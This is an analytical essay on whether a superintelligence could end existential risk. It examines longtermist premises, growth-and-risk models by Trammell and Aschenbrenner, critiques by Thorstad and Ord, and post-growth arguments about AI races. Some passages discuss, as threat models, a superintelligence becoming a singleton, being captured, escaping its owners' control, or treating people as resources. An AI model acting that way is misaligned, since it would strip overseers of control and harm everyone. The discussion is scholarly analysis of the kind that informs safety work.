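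Both would be huge projects, but engineers understand the physics, and thirty years might well be enough. The politics could be harder. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, and a mission that only partly succeeded could move the point of impact from one country to another. Governments would have to decide who launches, who pays and who bears that risk.

The longtermist replies that assuming thirty years of warning makes the problem too easy. Astronomers discovered the comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and it passed very close to Mars less than two years later. If a comet like that were heading for Earth, human engineers would probably not have time to build a deflection mission, but a superintelligence with access to factories might, and could save everyone. However, better telescopes could also lengthen the warning, and Ord estimates the existential risk from all asteroid and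 comet impacts at only one in a million per century.

The obstacle to preventing nuclear war is mainly political rather than technical. Governments have known for decades how to dismantle a warhead, but each fears that its rivals would keep theirs. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could help by advising on the likely consequences of major decisions. Longtermists can fairly add that some political failures stem partly from a lack of information. A state may refuse to disarm because it cannot check that others are disarming too, and AI inspectors that could detect every hidden missile would remove that reason. But a government that wants missiles to threaten a neighbour would still have a reason to keep them.

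A superintelligence might also end the nuclear standoff without anyone's agreement. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it would probably be able to develop weapons "capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". It would then be stronger than every state, and everyone's safety would depend on who directed it. Building it could also be dangerous, because a government that expected to be disarmed would have a reason to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance.

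Engineered pandemics pose both a scientific and a political problem. Scientists lack vaccines that work against every plausible virus, and governments have been unwilling to pay for the defences that already exist. Superintelligence might solve the scientific problem, but Yudkowsky observed that weapons have usually come before the defences against them. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. Even a superintelligence may be unable to design an affordable defence against some future weapon.

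*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats premise 3 as true by definition because an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. This goes too far, since the definition covers only the system's intelligence and goals. It doesn't guarantee that a defence is physically possible or that people would let the system install it. The longtermist's best reply is that even if the system could not block an attack under way, it could detect the preparations and prevent the attack. To do this, it would need to monitor laboratories everywhere and have the authority to intervene.

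### Premise 4: who controls the protector

A protector with that much power must stay friendly to humanity for a very long time. Bostrom gave a reason to think that a friendly superintelligence would not choose to change its top goal. If that goal is X, replacing it with Y would make X less likely, so the system has a reason not to. He applied this argument to a system with a clearly identified top goal and recommended building a superintelligence that way.

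Today's leading AI systems do not have that design. They are neural networks whose goals result from training, and developers cannot read those goals directly. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that neural networks were too opaque for the purpose. Bostrom's argument also covers only deliberate change by the system itself. Accidents, hackers or new instructions from its owners could still corrupt a system that would never choose to change.

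Even a perfectly stable system might serve the wrong people. Bostrom warned in 2003 that its creators could build it to serve themselves or whoever paid for it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow into unrivalled dominance. A group that automated AI research would improve its systems faster than its competitors, interfere with their work, and turn its advantage into economic and then military power. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* warns that authoritarian rulers could use superintelligence to conquer the world and enforce total control at home. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe if it never lost power.

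The features that would make good protection last would also make a tyranny last. Letting people correct the system may allow some of them to capture it, but preventing all interference would also prevent anyone from repairing a mistake in its goals. Suppose designers keep the system correctable and reduce the chance of capture to one in 10,000 per year. It would then have a 90% chance of avoiding capture for a thousand years but only a 37% chance of avoiding it for ten thousand, which falls far short of existential security.

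A rival system could also replace the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared building one AI after another to dealing cards from a deck. If the ace of clubs is a hostile superintelligence, it will turn up eventually unless something stops the dealing. An AI that limits its own abilities gives no lasting protection if it cannot prevent others from building something stronger. The first superintelligence, or the people in charge of it, would therefore have to restrain every later one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* raises the possibility that the first superintelligence would become a "singleton", a single authority with no serious rival. Capture is most dangerous under that arrangement.

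One of longtermists' two replies is that a good initial goal could make people less eager to capture the system. Bostrom proposed that every person should get a significant share of the benefits, and thought the benefits could be so large that even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. People who expect such a life have less reason to fight over control, though some may want power for its own sake.

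The other reply is that the protector need not last forever. It might only have to keep humanity safe until there are self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, so that one disaster could no longer kill everyone, and until people have designed better institutions. This makes premise 4 much easier to believe, because the protector would have to work reliably for perhaps a century rather than a million years. But the later safety would come from those settlements and institutions, and longtermists would have to explain why humanity could not build them more slowly without superintelligence. They would presumably answer that humanity might not survive long enough, which depends on the size of the background risk.

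### Premise 5: a century of inventions in a decade

Premise 5 requires comparing the risk that superintelligence removes with the risk it adds. The added risk comes both from an AI that turns against people and from the other technologies that AI would help people invent. The risk from those technologies remains even if the AI does exactly what its users ask.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI capable of doing research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They ask readers to consider the discoveries and inventions made between 1925 and 2025, which include penicillin and the contraceptive pill, but also the atomic bomb and biological and chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think that automated AI research could compress a decade of progress into a year.

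At ten times the historical pace, the twelve years between the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction and the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to about fourteen months. Parliaments, courts and treaty negotiations would not automatically speed up to match. If AI-assisted research suddenly allowed a navy to locate every enemy missile submarine, governments that had relied on those submarines to deter an attack would have very little time to find a replacement. Their rivals might then find a surprise nuclear strike more attractive.

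Compression reduces state risk, because humanity spends fewer years in each vulnerable condition, but it does not reduce transition risk and may increase it. If ten dangerous inventions each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6% whether they arrive over a century or a decade. If having less time to prepare raises the risk from each to 2%, the total becomes 18.3%.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology so that it could guard against nanotechnology's dangers, but he also expected it to develop nanotechnology very quickly. This weakens the order-of-arrival argument, because putting superintelligence first might leave only a few months between the two. That could be enough time if the system were already in a position to restrain dangerous uses, but it would be much too short if its owners were still arguing over who was allowed to control it.

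Longtermists reply that AI would speed up defence and decision-making as well as weapons research. A system that designed a new virus in a week might design the vaccine just as fast, and AI advisers could help governments understand both. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this but argue that people cannot always leave the new problems to future AI systems. Some decisions may have to be made before reliable AI advisers exist, and a head start for one country or company may be impossible to reverse. They recommend preparing for these decisions now, in addition to making AI systems safe.

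Developers could also try to use early systems for protective inventions, such as vaccines, pathogen detection and treaty verification, before using them for anything that could serve as a weapon. But competing firms and governments would have to accept the same restraint, and each would have something to gain by breaking it.

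## Whether faster technological growth lowers total risk

Part of the case for superintelligence as a protector is that every year spent in a vulnerable world adds risk. The same reasoning might favour speeding up all technology, which is the opposite of what many environmentalists have urged since the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth.

Aschenbrenner turned the argument for speed into an economic model, which he drafted in 2019 and issued as a working paper in 2020. In *Securing posterity*, a popular essay for Works in Progress, he asked whether humanity must choose "safe stagnation" for the sake of later generations, and answered that stagnation is the dangerous choice. He and the economist Philip Trammell have since rebuilt the model, and the equations and numbers here come from their December 2024 version. In the abstract of a December 2025 revision, they conclude that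 the risk-minimising growth rate "is typically positive and may easily be high".

### Moving faster along a fixed path

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level brings dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and defences, such as fast vaccine development. If technology passes through every level once, we can add up the cumulative risk level by level instead of year by year:

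H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and dA/dt is how fast technology advances. A society that advances twice as fast spends half as long at each level and accumulates half the risk there.

Suppose a society faces 50 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, then 50 years at 0.3%, and is safe after that. Its cumulative risk is 0.2 and its chance of survival is 82%. If it passes through both periods in half the time, the cumulative risk is 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90%. People living through the faster version would see the annual risk triple after 25 years instead of 50, and might reasonably conclude that growth was making them less safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is misleading, because the total risk is lower.

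A temporary acceleration can't improve the chance of lasting survival if the hazard doesn't fall towards zero fast enough, because catastrophe is then eventually certain with or without it. A permanent acceleration sometimes can, because it may make the hazard fall fast enough.

If technology stagnates permanently, the annual risk of catastrophe stays fixed above zero, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The annual risk might be much lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century again. After enough repeats, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

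This result applies to a society that freezes everything affecting its safety, including its defences and laws. A steady-state economy that kept improving its vaccines would not be stagnant in this sense. The result also does not show that a short halt is very dangerous, because catastrophe becomes certain only if the halt lasts forever.

Stagnation can also last a very long time before catastrophe ends it. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that if risk is low today and would rise very high before falling, stopping growth might be better than continuing. Suppose a society could stop at a hazard of 0.01% a year, or continue through two dangerous centuries with a cumulative hazard of 1 and then be safe. If it stops, it has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years but no chance of lasting forever. If it continues, it has a 37% chance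 of lasting a thousand years and the same chance of lasting forever. Continuing is therefore better only for people who care enough about what happens after the first thousand years.

The effect of faster growth on AI risk also depends on the time horizon. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that in one of Aschenbrenner's graphs, faster growth appears to raise the risk of extinction over the next hundred years. If AI determines humanity's fate within that time, the benefits shown later in the graph would come too late.

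### How wealth could buy safety

So far nothing in the model explains why the hazard would ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second version supplies a reason by letting society trade consumption for safety. Technology A now also sets the most that people could consume, and actual consumption is

C = Ax

where x is a policy choice between 0 and 1. At x = 1, society consumes everything it can. A lower x means giving up some consumption, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is proportional to

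A^α x^β

with β greater than both α and 1, and α greater than 0. Better technology therefore raises the hazard unless society becomes more careful.

In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard doubles. If they hold consumption constant, x falls to one half, and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half its old level. Growth therefore lets a society become safer without consuming less.

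In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption to allow, by weighing consumption today against the loss of the future, which is discounted at 2% a year. When people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, and eventually the planner cuts x fast enough for the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted-U path an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use for pollution, which may rise as a poor country industrialises and fall once its people can afford to clean it up.

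Humanity can survive only if the hazard falls quickly enough, which depends on γ, a measure of how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. If γ is 1.5, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/√C, so consumption must quadruple for the risk to halve. Because consumption grows exponentially, that is fast enough to give humanity a positive chance of lasting forever. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard never approaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several macroeconomic studies to support a value above 1, but those studies concern ordinary economic choices and are weak evidence of how a civilisation would treat a risk of extinction.

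Their simulation, which illustrates the model and is not a forecast, starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They chose the parameters so that the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks at about 0.18% around 2049. Humanity's chance of avoiding every human-made catastrophe from today onwards is then about 65%.

A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the 65% by about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap itself carried a one-off risk of a little over 1%, humanity would be no safer.

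Although the argument favours growth, it implies large sacrifices in consumption. In the simulation, a century after the planner first cuts x, people are giving up at least 70% of what they could consume. Their consumption still grows, but in the long run at about 0.8% a year, while technology improves at 2%. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a ten-thousandth of one per cent of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true sacrifice because it leaves out the cost of regulation, but the true sacrifice is still far smaller than the one in the simulation.

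Slow growth is not enough in this model to give humanity any chance of lasting forever. With the same parameters, technology has to improve faster than the fifth power of time, so adding a fixed amount each year would fail. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that caring more about the future has an effect similar to being richer: halving the planner's discount rate changes policy about as much as doubling the level of technology. A post-growth economist could fairly respond that governments should try patience first, but a one-time increase in patience lowers the hazard only once, while continued growth keeps lowering it.

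### When the danger comes from the change itself

Developing technology faster doesn't let a society escape transition risk, such as the danger from a virology experiment or from switching on a new kind of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this risk by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of technological progress raised to the power ζ.

If policy stays fixed, ζ determines how doubling the speed of progress changes total risk. At ζ = 1, which the economist Charles Jones assumes in his models of AI risk, each experiment carries the same risk whether it happens early or late, so total risk does not change. At ζ = 2, running experiments closer together makes each one more dangerous, and total risk doubles. At ζ = ½, total risk falls by about 29%.

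A good policy response helps, because a planner who sees more danger will cut x further. Once the planner starts restraining consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's parameters. Until then, the limit on ζ is still 1. In the simulation, restraint is about 25 years away, so the limit of 5 doesn't yet apply.

The formula also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Wastewater monitoring might work this way, since the same system can catch a leak from any laboratory, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this part of their model "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

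A passage from the December 2025 version, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reprints, draws a more balanced conclusion. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk. The safest growth rate is then finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk to escape.

Suppose the world faces a 0.2% annual risk of existential catastrophe from other causes for 100 years, then deploys a superintelligence that has a 10% chance of causing one. Assume that a successful deployment ends all later risk. The chance of survival is e^(−0.2) × 0.9, or about 74%. If the world moves twice as fast, the period before deployment lasts 50 years, and the chance of survival rises to about 81% if the AI risk stays at 10%. But if haste raises the AI risk to 20%, the chance of survival is about 72%, slightly lower than at the original speed.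 The two speeds give the same chance of survival when haste raises the AI risk to about 18.6%.

The break-even point depends heavily on the background risk. Ord's estimates imply about 0.08% a year, and those of Pamlin and Armstrong about 0.01%.

| Background risk per year | Survival at normal speed | Survival at double speed, AI risk still 10% | Break-even AI risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
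| 0.2% | 74% | 81% | 18.6% |
| 0.08% | 83% | 86% | 13.5% |
| 0.01% | 89% | 90% | 10.4% |

At the lowest estimate of background risk, speeding up is harmful if it adds even half a percentage point to the risk from AI. A longtermist who wants to speed up therefore needs either a high estimate of background risk or good evidence that AI is nearly as safe when people build it quickly, and neither is currently available.

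The table can also be used to assess a slowdown. If technology advances at half speed, the dangerous period lasts 200 years instead of 100. If other hazards carry a risk of 0.2% a year, even eliminating the AI risk would not offset the risk added by the extra century. At 0.08% a year, the slowdown would lower total risk if it cut the AI risk from 10% to below about 2.5%.

### Safety that does not keep up

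Both the fixed-path model and the policy model can fail if safety does not advance with everything else. The fixed-path model assumes that every technology and institution that affects risk speeds up together. Speeding up AI while vaccines, treaties and regulators continue at their old pace violates that assumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which an unbalanced acceleration is disastrous.

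In their example, technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on their own fixed timetable. The hazard starts at 10% a century, and safety measures multiply it by 1/(1 + t)², where t is in centuries. If dangerous technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard levels off at 0.2 and humanity has an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls, but too slowly for the cumulative hazard to level off, so the chance of indefinite survival is zero.

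Some commentators have ignored this condition. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article about the paper, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that broad slowdowns can backfire, but they say explicitly that this is no argument against regulating risky technologies. In their policy model, faster growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

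The policy model depends on governments responding well. Some evidence suggests that richer societies care more about safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that standard economic models predict this shift and seem consistent with the data. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that 300 years ago people made no apparent effort to prevent human-made existential catastrophes, because they barely had the concept. But preventing an engineered pandemic requires international cooperation, whereas a country can buy safer cars and cleaner air for its citizens on its own.

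In a series of forum posts, Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts examined Aschenbrenner's original model, in which an economy produces consumption goods that raise the hazard and safety goods that lower it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* explains that the outcome depends mainly on which effect is stronger. If consumption raises the hazard much more than safety goods reduce it, catastrophe is inevitable however rich society becomes. Otherwise there is some chance of avoiding it, and the risk follows a Kuznets curve. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't use the model to tell which case applies.

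*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* is more favourable to another disputed assumption, that danger comes from production and not from knowledge, because a civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any. But the post also notes that the model leaves out transition risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner later added, and that countries tend to underfund safety because it is a global public good and most of the benefit goes to others.

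If twenty equal countries replaced the single planner in the 2024 simulation, each would pay the full cost of its own restraint but count only a twentieth of the benefit. On a rough calculation, they would start to restrain themselves about a century later than the planner would, and the hazard would peak at around 1.5% a year instead of 0.18%. Humanity's chance of lasting survival would fall from 65% to a few per cent.

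These countries' failure lowers the chance of survival, but faster growth would still help them, because each would become more careful as it grew richer. Faster growth does harm when safety takes a fixed number of years regardless of wealth, as it may if diplomats need a decade to negotiate a treaty or regulators need to watch a technology in use before they understand it. Whether faster growth lowers total risk therefore depends in large part on whether safety depends more on wealth or on time.

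AI could also invalidate the model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) limits the Kuznets result to an economy "with humans still in charge" and adds that a lack of coordination could prevent it. If people lose control of an AI system, the greater demand for safety that comes with wealth will not protect them.

### Whether the time of perils will end

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations might go through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to prevent it. Some would survive and become safe, while others would not. Many longtermists think humanity is in such a period now.

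Thorstad argues that their case depends on this claim more than they recognise. He starts with a model in which every century is equally valuable and equally risky. If the risk is 20% a century, the expected future after this century is worth only four centuries of life, because humanity probably won't last much longer. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of a century. It is worth the same if the risk is 2%, so high risk does not by itself make protection astronomically valuable.

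Protection becomes far more valuable if the danger is temporary, but Thorstad shows that the dangerous period has to be short and the risk afterwards very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. In his model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries of life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the value falls to about three centuries. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% a century, the value is about 1.6 centuries.

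Thorstad doubts that the danger will end this way. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that pessimism about current risk undermines the case for reducing it. One of his targets is the Kuznets curve in Aschenbrenner's original paper. According to a *Summary* of his argument, he objects that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the growth of technology plausibly drives the worst risks. Lower consumption would not make engineered pathogens less dangerous, for example.

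Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that longtermists have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it. They also think they have answered Thorstad's objection with their newer model. In that model, technology raises the hazard even if policy does not change, but the risk can still fall because people accept stricter policy as they get richer.

This answers the objection as he stated it, but a similar one remains. The hazard can fall without consumption collapsing only because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. This means that when technology improves, a society that spends all of the gains on safety can always make itself safer than before. They defend the assumption by arguing that if it were false, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, so the speed of growth would make no difference. That is a good reason to concentrate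 on the hopeful case when choosing a policy, but it isn't evidence that the hopeful case is true, which is what Thorstad doubts. If one person with cheap equipment could eventually make a pathogen that no amount of spending could stop, β would not stay above α.

The simulated time of perils is also long. Three centuries after the peak, the hazard is still around 0.04% a year, or about 4% a century, and it then takes well over a century to halve. Protection is most valuable in Thorstad's model when the danger ends quickly, but in the simulation the risk declines gradually.

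### Whether progress brings the end closer

Progress might seem good even if humanity never becomes permanently safe, because it makes life better sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord finds a gap in this argument. He imagines moving all progress forward by a year, including science, wealth and moral norms, and asks what happens at the end of human history.

Suppose a civilisation lasts five centuries, and its quality of life rises from 1 in the first century to 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the centuries that follow, for a total of 15. Now suppose its progress jumps ahead by one century at the start. If an external event such as the death of the sun ends the civilisation on a fixed date, the levels become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. But if it ends because people reach a technology that destroys them, the end also comes a century earlier. The levels are then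 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14, because the jump removes the first century and adds nothing to the rest.

Ord compares speeding up progress, when this also brings humanity's end forward, to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Ord thinks progress could bring forward an end caused by nuclear war or running out of resources, but not one caused by an asteroid impact. Since natural extinction risk is so small, he thinks it's hard to justify general progress as a defence against it.

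Ord's second case seems to contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner because the two arguments make different assumptions about where growth leads. Ord's case assumes that a destructive technology lies ahead and that people will reach it. In the fixed-path model, a society may get through its dangerous technologies without disaster, and moving through them faster improves its odds. If the risk comes from each new invention rather than from the time people live with it, moving faster doesn't improve the odds and only makes a catastrophe arrive earlier.

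Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly ask whether humanity survives forever, while Ord asks how much good life it has before it ends. When lasting survival is impossible, its probability stays at zero however fast technology grows, but acceleration can still shorten humanity's life. A society that stops growing at a hazard of 0.01% a year can expect to last 10,000 years. If it grows into a world with a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year, it can expect to last about 1,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can have this effect when γ is below 1.

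Ord says his argument leaves open the view that progress is better than stasis, but he thinks advocates of progress need to address how humanity is likely to end, which they can't learn from histories of rising living standards. If advancing everything together turned out to be harmful while advancing some fields was still good, then advancing only the other fields would be worse than advancing everything. Ord suggests that the fields to advance might be moral and institutional, and that the ones to delay might include science, technology and the economy.

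## The argument that AI is a product of growth pressure

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model growth as something a planner can speed up or slow down. Post-growth writers think growth pressure leaves nobody in a position to do this today. They see advanced AI as a product of that pressure and expect it to be dangerous for the same reason. Their argument has four premises:

1. Competition selects firms and states that expand.
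2. Companies build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, under that selection.
3. The selection rewards speed and autonomy over safety.
4. AI built this way is more dangerous than AI built under other goals.

Someone who accepts all four claims has a reason to change the economy before anyone builds superintelligence, or at least to take AI out of the market. That reason is much weaker if they accept only the first three, because AI that companies build in a hurry might still be safer than AI that rival armies build in secret.

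Rollo's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* gives the bluntest version of the argument, calling AI risk "the apex of growth mania". Rollo, who works for the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, argues that companies are racing towards general AI mainly because replacing human labour would be so profitable. He adds in brackets that a geopolitical arms race is another explanation, which does not depend on growth.

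### Pueyo's thought experiment

Most writers on superintelligence treat the danger as a technical failure in which programmers specify the wrong goal or the goal later drifts. Pueyo considers what danger would remain without that failure. In his thought experiment, engineers have solved the technical side of alignment, technology is close to its physical limits, and governments do little except support markets. Firms then compete to grow.

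He works out what happens to people from an equation for retained earnings, the money that firms keep to reinvest:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − net taxes

Payments to owners are the dividends and interest that firms pay to households, and depreciation is the value equipment loses as it wears out. The terms that firms subtract include nearly everything people live on. A firm that pays out less keeps more and grows faster. Today no firm can cut these payments very far, because it needs workers, managers, investors and the goodwill of governments. In the thought experiment, superintelligent machines remove those needs.

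In Pueyo's argument, wages fall to what a worker needs to survive, or to zero if machines are cheaper. Machines may not be cheaper for every job, because they use scarce minerals while human bodies are made of common elements. People might therefore keep some simple work while AI replaces senior managers. Owners also lose out, because once machines allocate capital, a firm with no owners to pay can outgrow one that pays dividends. Automated systems already made between half and two thirds of US share trades when Pueyo wrote. With most people too poor to buy much, firms sell mainly to one another. The economy could keep expanding with hardly anyone in it, even though no programmer chose that outcome.

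Pueyo's argument is also a reply to Bostrom's hope that even a tiny share of an enormous economy would give everyone a very good life. The value of a share depends on prices. If output grows a thousandfold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 1%, their money income rises tenfold. But if machines compete with farms for land and energy, and food becomes fifty times as expensive, people can afford only a fifth as much food as before.

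The argument is weakest where it infers that a firm that grows more slowly loses out. Suppose two firms start at equal size. One reinvests everything and grows at 10% a year, while the other pays dividends and grows at 5%. After fifty years the second has only 9% of their combined business, but it is more than eleven times its original size. The people who live on its dividends are worse off only if the bigger firm outbids them for something they need or uses its size to change the law. Pueyo's conclusion therefore depends on fixed resources and political power. He expects resource limits to constrain growth eventually, because the waste heat from energy use would warm the planet even if the energy came from nuclear fusion.

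Pueyo answers the objection that governments would step in by arguing that globalisation makes it hard for them to take power back from markets, and that competition would make profits paid to people who contribute nothing unstable. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2015 that nobody knew how to write rules for AI software. That point is weaker now that California, New York and the European Union have passed AI laws, though it is unclear whether such laws would restrain firms much cleverer than the regulators.

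Pueyo concedes that the consequences of superintelligence are hard to predict, and his scenario is deliberately extreme. It still shows that a machine can serve a firm perfectly and be bad for people, but it includes no estimate of how likely the extreme conditions are.

### Whether an AI inherits the economy's goal

O'Neill and colleagues call their version of the argument the economic alignment problem. They argue that if an economy is not aligned with human wellbeing and environmental sustainability, AI developed within it is unlikely to be aligned with them either. They add that developing general AI in an economy whose aim is endless growth would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", and that a superintelligence with that goal might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

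This further step confuses the goal of an economy with the training objective of a system inside it. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then reward it for answers that people or automated checks rate highly. Nothing in this process measures GDP. A drug company may develop an antibiotic to increase its revenue, but the antibiotic only kills bacteria. Similarly, a company that wants to grow can sell an AI that does not pursue growth.

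The best reply comes from Pueyo, whose argument never relied on the training objective. Competition can determine which AI systems attract money and what their owners tell them to do. For example, a delivery company might buy a general-purpose agent and instruct it to win as much of the market as possible. The agent would then pursue growth on its owner's behalf, even though it acquired no desire for growth in training. An owner who gave gentler instructions would lose customers to one who didn't. Some researchers wanted to design AI for this role. Pueyo quotes a 2015 review in *Science* that described progress towards *machina economicus*, an artificial version of the perfectly rational agent in economics textbooks.

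The repaired argument is more believable, but it is an argument for a different danger. Competition among obedient machines could lead to the slow dispossession that Pueyo describes. A superintelligence that consumes people as raw material would have to be out of its owners' control, a technical failure that could also happen in a post-growth economy.

O'Neill and colleagues propose to address the technical problem by replacing optimising (pushing one quantity as high as possible) with satisficing (meeting several needs sufficiently while staying within limits). Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a range in which everyone has enough and resource use stays within what the planet can bear. They find it harder to imagine disaster from an AI given this goal than from one told to maximise GDP.

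They are probably right that the task is safer, but developers cannot yet reliably give an AI either goal. Modest goals can also lead to extreme measures. An AI that must *guarantee* everyone enough food might decide it needs to control every farm.

### AI as the main remaining source of growth

Growth economics offers a separate reason to expect pressure to build AI, even if firms are neither greedy nor badly regulated. *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* (Naudé, 2023) starts from Paul Romer's theory that long-run growth comes from new ideas. For growth to continue indefinitely under this theory, entrepreneurs must keep looking for ideas, the population that produces them must keep growing, and research must not become less productive.

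Naudé argues that all three conditions are failing in the West. The ratio of new to old firms in the United States fell by half between 1978 and 2011, and population growth has slowed. He also cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that producing the same percentage growth in the United States takes about 41 times as much research effort as it did in the 1930s. The country has kept growing largely by employing many more researchers, which it can't do forever.

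Ageing adds to the pressure for growth. If a country's workforce shrinks by 1% a year, output per worker has to rise by about 1% a year just to keep total output constant, while the number of pensioners goes up.

AI that could do research would ease both problems, since a company can copy a program much faster than a country can raise and train a scientist. Few other technologies could help as much. However, Naudé treats general AI as only one possible way out of stagnation, with societal collapse as another prospect. The size of the economic benefit is also very uncertain. O'Neill and colleagues report forecasts that range from a few per cent of extra GDP over a decade to explosive growth. Even so, a finance minister with an ageing electorate could want to try AI without being sure that it will work.

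Post-growth writers can use this to explain why governments are reluctant to slow AI down. But Naudé thinks a society without growth becomes "zero-sum", meaning one group or country can gain only at another's expense. He blames the long slowdown in growth for trade wars, rising inequality and declining trust in government. If he is right, ending growth could intensify the rivalries that drive AI races.

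His evidence does not quite show this. It comes from economies that were organised to grow and then slowed down, whereas post-growth economists propose to redistribute work and income as part of ending growth. Trust in government may also have fallen for many other reasons. But no rich country has tried a planned end to growth, so post-growth economists have no evidence that it would reduce conflict either.

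### What the companies spend and earn

Frontier AI is expensive enough to make developers depend on investors. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of it went on chips and data centres. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX, which went public in June, plans to invest $88 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027.

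Revenue is also growing quickly in the divisions that rent out computing power. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% to $46 billion. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% to $33.2 billion and that Google's cloud sales more than doubled. These figures are only a rough guide to what AI earns, because cloud customers also pay for ordinary computing, and some of them are AI laboratories spending their investors' money.

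Google, Meta and Amazon together now invest more cash than they generate. Finance.ua, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that they had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short a year later. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) adds that Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Buybacks are one way to return money to shareholders, so two of the largest AI developers are paying their owners less and reinvesting more, as Pueyo's theory would predict.

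The owners don't seem to be the ones demanding it. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after it reported its results, and the four companies together lost almost $900 billion. The Business Times also reports that Google made its search engine less profitable by adding more AI to keep up with chatbots.

This behaviour fits the view of the economists Pueyo relies on, who think firms pursue growth more than profit. It also fits the much more ordinary explanation that managers accept losses now because they expect large profits later or fear losing their main business to a rival. Competition is a cause of the spending in all of these explanations, but the figures cannot show that a general drive to expand causes the competition.

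### Why competition favours autonomy and haste

The claim that selection rewards autonomy is the easier part of premise 3 to defend. An employer who pays an accountant $80,000 a year might gain $16,000 from a tool that makes her 20% more productive, but up to $80,000 from an agent that does her whole job. As long as the agent works, a developer can charge more for it than for the tool.

Customers pay for some kinds of safety. A developer whose agent deletes a client's files will lose business, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent that. Their commercial reason to prevent extinction is much weaker, because almost all of the loss would fall on people outside the company and nobody would survive to hold the company liable.

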